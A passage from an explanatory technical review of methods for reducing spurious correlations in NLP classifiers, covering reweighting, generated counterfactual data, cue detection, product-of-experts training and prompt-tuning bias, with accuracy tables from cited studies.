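|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| With counterfactual copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After reweighting | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Either way, the template no longer predicts the label. For a template word, adding the copies amounts to the multi-template training described earlier. But swapping templates doesn't affect a cue inside the review, such as "not". Breaking that correlation would require editing the reviews, either by adding "not" to positive reviews without changing their sentiment or by turning negative reviews into positive ones that keep the word.

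Reweighting takes less work than making edited copies, but it depends heavily on the 20 items that break the pattern, each of which counts nine times as much as an item that fits it. By a standard formula, the weighted set carries about as much information as 72 equally weighted items. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) notes that estimates based on propensities vary a lot on text, where few items may break the pattern. If "Verdict" had always appeared with Positive, no weights could have balanced the counts, but edited copies still could have.

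The case for these methods rests on four premises:

1. Someone knows the cue or can find it.
2. The edit changes only the cue.
3. The generated items bring no new cue of their own.
4. A cue removed in one setting stays removed in others.

Reweighting doesn't edit or generate examples, so it needs only the first and the last. Nearly all the evidence concerns cues in the input text, such as negation words, topics and writing styles. The exception is work on tuned prompts.

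### Finding the cue

One can list candidate cues and test each of them. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this for SNLI and MNLI. Their candidates were single words and pairs of words, the length of the second sentence, its overlap with the first, and the guesses of a model that sees only the second sentence. For each feature and label they compute

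$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. For "Verdict" and Positive, z is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8. Nine positives out of ten would give only 2.5, because z is higher when the same imbalance appears in more items. A high z doesn't show whether a feature is a spurious cue or a legitimate reason for the label. "Superb" would also get a high z in film reviews, so a person still has to decide which features ought to be irrelevant.

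*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) tried to identify spurious words automatically by training a classifier to separate them from genuine ones. Removing words in order of how spurious they seemed improved worst-case accuracy.

Some cues are broader than words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, looked at concepts such as food or music, which should not decide whether a review is positive. ChatGPT marked which texts mentioned each concept, and on one concept it agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time. For tasks with two labels, the measure of bias is

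$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}$$

Each Δ is the model's accuracy on texts with that label that mention the concept, minus its accuracy on those that don't. If mentioning music raised accuracy on positive film reviews by 5 points and lowered it on negative ones by 7, the bias would be 12. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, had a bias of 12.1 for music after ordinary fine-tuning. Reviews that mention music probably differ from the others in other ways too, which could explain part of this bias.

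A list of words would have missed most of these shortcuts. When Zhou and colleagues blanked out the ten words most closely tied to each concept, the average size of the bias across eight concepts fell only from 4.9 to 4.4.

If nobody knows the cue, a model's own mistakes may reveal it. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, call their method the causally calibrated robust classifier, or CCR. It works in three steps:

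1. Fine-tune BERT as usual, with a penalty that makes the entries of its last vector vary independently.
2. Within each class, treat the training items the model gets right as the ones that fit the cue and the items it gets wrong as the ones that break it. The sizes of these groups give the estimated propensities.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with inverse propensity weights. An added term favours entries of the vector that are necessary and sufficient for the right answer, which the program tests by setting each entry to zero.

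The table gives accuracy in per cent over all test items and in the worst group, the combination of label and cue on which the model is least accurate.

| Dataset | Cue | Ordinary, all | Ordinary, worst group | CCR, all | CCR, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mentions of gender, race and similar traits | 92.6 | 57.4 | 90.0 | 70.7 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 82.4 | 67.9 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
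| Yelp reviews | Style of Hemingway or Shakespeare | 92.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| Beer reviews | Comments on looks or smell | 95.4 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 93.0 |

The gains are largest on the two datasets where the cue arose naturally. In the MultiNLI training data, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with the 33% expected if the three labels were evenly split. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

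A model can also get an item wrong because the item is hard or mislabeled, and CCR would then give extra weight to the wrong items. The test of necessity measures only how much the model's answer depends on an entry, so an entry that encodes "not" may pass easily if "not" predicts the label in the training data. Separating causes from cues therefore depends mostly on the weights. On the Yelp reviews, neither the weights nor the added term raised worst-group accuracy by as much as a point when used alone, but the full method raised it by nearly four.

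Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, score each word by the probability that the sentiment would change without it (necessity) and the probability that adding it would produce the sentiment (sufficiency). Earlier methods kept the words with a large causal effect on the label, but that effect shrinks when a sentence has several such words. Deleting "brilliant" from "a brilliant, moving film" leaves the review positive, so "brilliant" looks unimportant. Cheng and colleagues treat words that score high on both measures as causes and use this division to train the classifier contrastively, as in CoIN. Estimating the two probabilities requires assuming that a word's effect on sentiment runs in a consistent direction, but "funny" is praise for a comedy and a complaint about the taste of a soup.

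A newer method needs someone to describe the cue in words. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, turn a description such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway" into a vector v, and then correct the vector h of each text:

$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\,(\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, v, \qquad \alpha = h \cdot v$$

The number α measures how strongly the text shows the cue, ᾱ is the average for texts with that cue, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Combined with a training rule that emphasises the worst groups, the method reached 74.1% in the worst group on the toxic comments. But the baseline scores come from Zhou and Zhu's paper, which used BERT, and the new method uses a different text encoder, which may explain some of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less precise when the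 cue is unknown or nobody can describe it.

### Changing only the cue

Zhou and colleagues balanced their training data in two ways. When a concept appeared mostly in positive reviews, they either dropped positive reviews that mentioned it or had ChatGPT add it to negative reviews that didn't. The table gives DistilBERT's averages over the eight concepts.

| Training data | Average size of the bias | Accuracy on texts with the concept (%) |
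|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 79.2 |
| Majority items dropped | 3.4 | 79.4 |
| Generated items added | 2.7 | 80.4 |

Adding items worked better than dropping them and did not reduce accuracy, but the results varied by concept. The bias for music fell from 12.1 to 4.1, while the bias for style in shoe reviews fell only from 11.6 to 9.2.

The edits changed more than the cue. In one published example, ChatGPT had to add a mention of food to a disappointed review of a zoo, and it wrote that the food options "consisted of a small cafe with limited choices", which added another complaint. A model trained on such examples could learn that complaints about food are negative without learning that a mention of food is neutral.

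In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced the words that seemed to cause the label with antonyms and flipped the label, so that every other word appeared with both labels. A classifier trained on the original data lost 10% to 37% of its accuracy on counterfactual texts written by people. Adding the generated texts to the training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25%. This is a fairly good test because people wrote the test texts and a program wrote the added training texts. But the method fails if it picks the wrong word. For example, changing "dark" to "light" in "I loved the dark humour" wouldn't make the review negative.

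Masking suspicious words can also remove the evidence for the label. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) finds the words on which a model's answer depends most, masks them, and penalises the model for answering the masked and full texts differently. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", this could mask "excellent", which is the reason for the label. *DBR* therefore masks the words only some of the time, with a probability for each example that depends on how confidently a model can guess the label from those words alone. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, where word overlap is misleading, from 62.4% to 68.6%, and left its MNLI accuracy at 84.5%. Masking every time gave 67.4% on HANS and 83.9% on MNLI.

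Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, avoid choosing between words by replacing all the names of things and events:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads a reasoning problem with its worked solution and replaces each event or thing with a numbered symbol. Two or three examples checked by people show it how.
2. A program assigns each symbol a random capital letter, so no letter can come to predict an answer.
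3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on the rewritten problems.
4. New problems go through the same replacement before the model sees them.

They tested this on PrOntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from given facts, and on CLadder, which asks questions about cause and effect. Each has a set of familiar problems, a set whose events contradict common sense, and a set with made-up names such as "xevu". They trained the model only on the familiar problems, with worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

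| Dataset and training size | Training | Familiar | Against common sense | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 problems | Ordinary | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 100 problems | Letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder, 100 problems | Ordinary | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
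| CLadder, 100 problems | Letters | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Letters | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, the letters greatly improved performance on problems that contradict common sense, while additional ordinary training hardly helped. On CLadder, ordinary training did as well on such problems as on familiar ones, so there was little shortcut to remove. The gain with 100 problems vanished with more data, so letters probably make the task easier to learn from few examples.

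Gui and Ji report that performance on familiar problems falls by no more than 3%. That holds with 90% of the data, but with 100 PrOntoQA problems it fell by 12 points. Because GPT-4o-mini also rewrites the test problems, the fine-tuned model never sees a misleading name, so the results don't show that it has learned to ignore one. Gui and Ji also warn that replacing names may remove useful context.

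### Keeping new cues out of generated data

A generator that learns from a biased dataset can reproduce the bias. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write labeled sentence pairs like those in SNLI, then filtered the output. The filter builds a dataset batch by batch and rejects any pair containing a feature that has one of the highest z values for the pair's label in the dataset so far. It rejected about 85% of the pairs, and Wu and colleagues warn that adding the unfiltered pairs to SNLI would have strengthened its spurious correlations.

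They then trained the generator further on the original items that passed the filter, and trained it to make the cue words in the others less likely. They also fine-tuned a second model on the original data and discarded generated pairs whose labels it gave a low probability. This removed many ungrammatical or mislabelled pairs, but the second model may rely on the old cues, so it could favour pairs that contain them.

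Wu and colleagues also combined their data with a product of experts, a method that changes the loss instead of the data. One first trains a weak model b that sees only the cue. While the main model p trains, the loss uses the two together:

$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Suppose b gives Positive a probability of 90% because the prompt contains "Verdict", and the main model still gives it 50%. The combined prediction is then 90% Positive. If the review is positive, the probability of the correct label is only 10 points short of 100%, and training barely changes the main model. If the review is negative, it is 90 points short, and training pushes the main model nine times as hard, the same ratio as with the inverse propensity weights. Only the main model makes predictions at test time.

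The table gives BERT-base's accuracy, in per cent, after training on versions of SNLI. SNLI-hard contains the test items that a model gets wrong when given only the second sentence.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Original data plus filtered generated data | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Filtered original data plus filtered generated data | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Product of experts, original data | 90.3 | 82.9 |
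| Product of experts, both filtered | 87.7 | 84.5 |

The product of experts matched training on the filtered data on SNLI-hard, with almost no loss on SNLI, and it didn't require training a generator. Combining the two methods gave the best score on SNLI-hard but the worst on SNLI.

The filter catches only the features on its list. When ChatGPT adds a concept only to negative reviews, ChatGPT's writing style could become a cue for "Negative", and a measure built around the concept wouldn't detect that. According to *PairCFR*, a paper on contrastive training with paired counterfactuals, recent research has also found that models trained on counterfactuals may rely too much on the edited words and neglect the rest of the text, which can hurt their results on other datasets.

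### Rebalancing a tuned prompt

Tuned prompts are the main case in which the template itself is at fault. The fault is usually a prompt bias rather than a shortcut like "Verdict". LAMA has one tuned prompt for each kind of fact, and that prompt is the same whatever the answer is, so the prompt can only store a preference for common answers.

In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured this preference by blanking out the subject of the question and computing the entropy of the ten most probable answers. Ten equally probable answers give about 2.3. With BERT-base, the average was 2.08 for handwritten prompts and 1.75 for prompts from P-tuning, which optimises vectors.

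One experiment rebalanced the tuning data by cutting the two most common answers for each kind of fact down to the count of the third. This made the answers more even but lowered accuracy on LAMA, by amounts ranging from 0.6 points for P-tuning with BERT to 5.2 for prefix-tuning, a related method. On WIKI-UNI, where the answers are balanced, the same change moved accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Most of the accuracy lost on LAMA therefore seems to have come from guessing common answers.

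Their own method, MeCoD, keeps all the tuning data and adds two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} - \lambda_1 H + \lambda_2 L_{\text{contrast}}$$

H is the entropy of the model's answers when the subject is blank, so lowering the loss spreads probability more evenly across the possible answers. The blank question serves as a counterfactual example because it keeps the template but gives no evidence. The contrastive term moves the model's vector towards the right answer and away from wrong answers that the template favours. With P-tuning and BERT-base, entropy rose to 2.14, and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.4% on LAMA and from 22.3% to 22.9% on WIKI-UNI.

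These gains in accuracy are small and hardly depend on how even the prompt's default answers are. Without the entropy term, the entropy fell back to 1.81, but accuracy on LAMA was still 50.3%.

### Losses on ordinary data and gains elsewhere

Li and colleagues compiled published results for several of these methods on BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary test data and on data where the cue misleads. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

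| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

Whether reweighting helps overall depends on the model's intended use. It loses 5.8 points on QQP and gains 23.9 on PAWS, so it gives a net gain if more than about a fifth of the questions resemble PAWS. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* argues more generally against removing a feature's influence completely.

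Small gains on HANS are hard to interpret because scores for the same kind of model can differ between papers by as much as the effect of a method. Wu and colleagues' ordinary BERT-base scored 54.4%, eight points below the figure in Li and colleagues' table. Comparisons within one paper are safer. Training on Wu and colleagues' filtered version of MNLI raised their BERT's HANS score to 67.7%, and its accuracy on a separate suite of seven adversarial tests rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, though accuracy on one of the seven, a set of stress tests, barely changed (69.2% to 69.3%). Stronger models benefited less, with RoBERTa-large gaining 2.9 points on HANS and at most 0.6 on the hard versions of MNLI.

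Li and colleagues suggest that such gains are limited because people can name only some of the biases in a dataset, and a model that loses one shortcut may use another. Balanced examples can also fail to remove a preference the model learned in pre-training. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight demonstrations with labels balanced across the concept, its bias for style in shoe reviews was still 11.6, compared with 12.6 when the demonstrations were deliberately unbalanced.
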